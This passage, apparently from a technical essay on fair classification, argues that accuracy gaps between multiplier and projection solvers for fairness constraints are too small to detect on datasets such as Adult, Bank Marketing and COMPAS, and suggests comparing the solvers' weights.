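The tie Zafar and colleagues reported between the covariance constraint and group thresholds falls well within this range. Most plausible differences between a multiplier solver and a projection solver on the same logistic regression would too. If the two classifiers disagreed on 1% of applicants, reliably detecting a 0.1-point difference in accuracy would require a test set of about 78,500 people. Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS are each smaller than that, even with their training data included. An engineer can learn more by checking whether the two solvers return the same weights.
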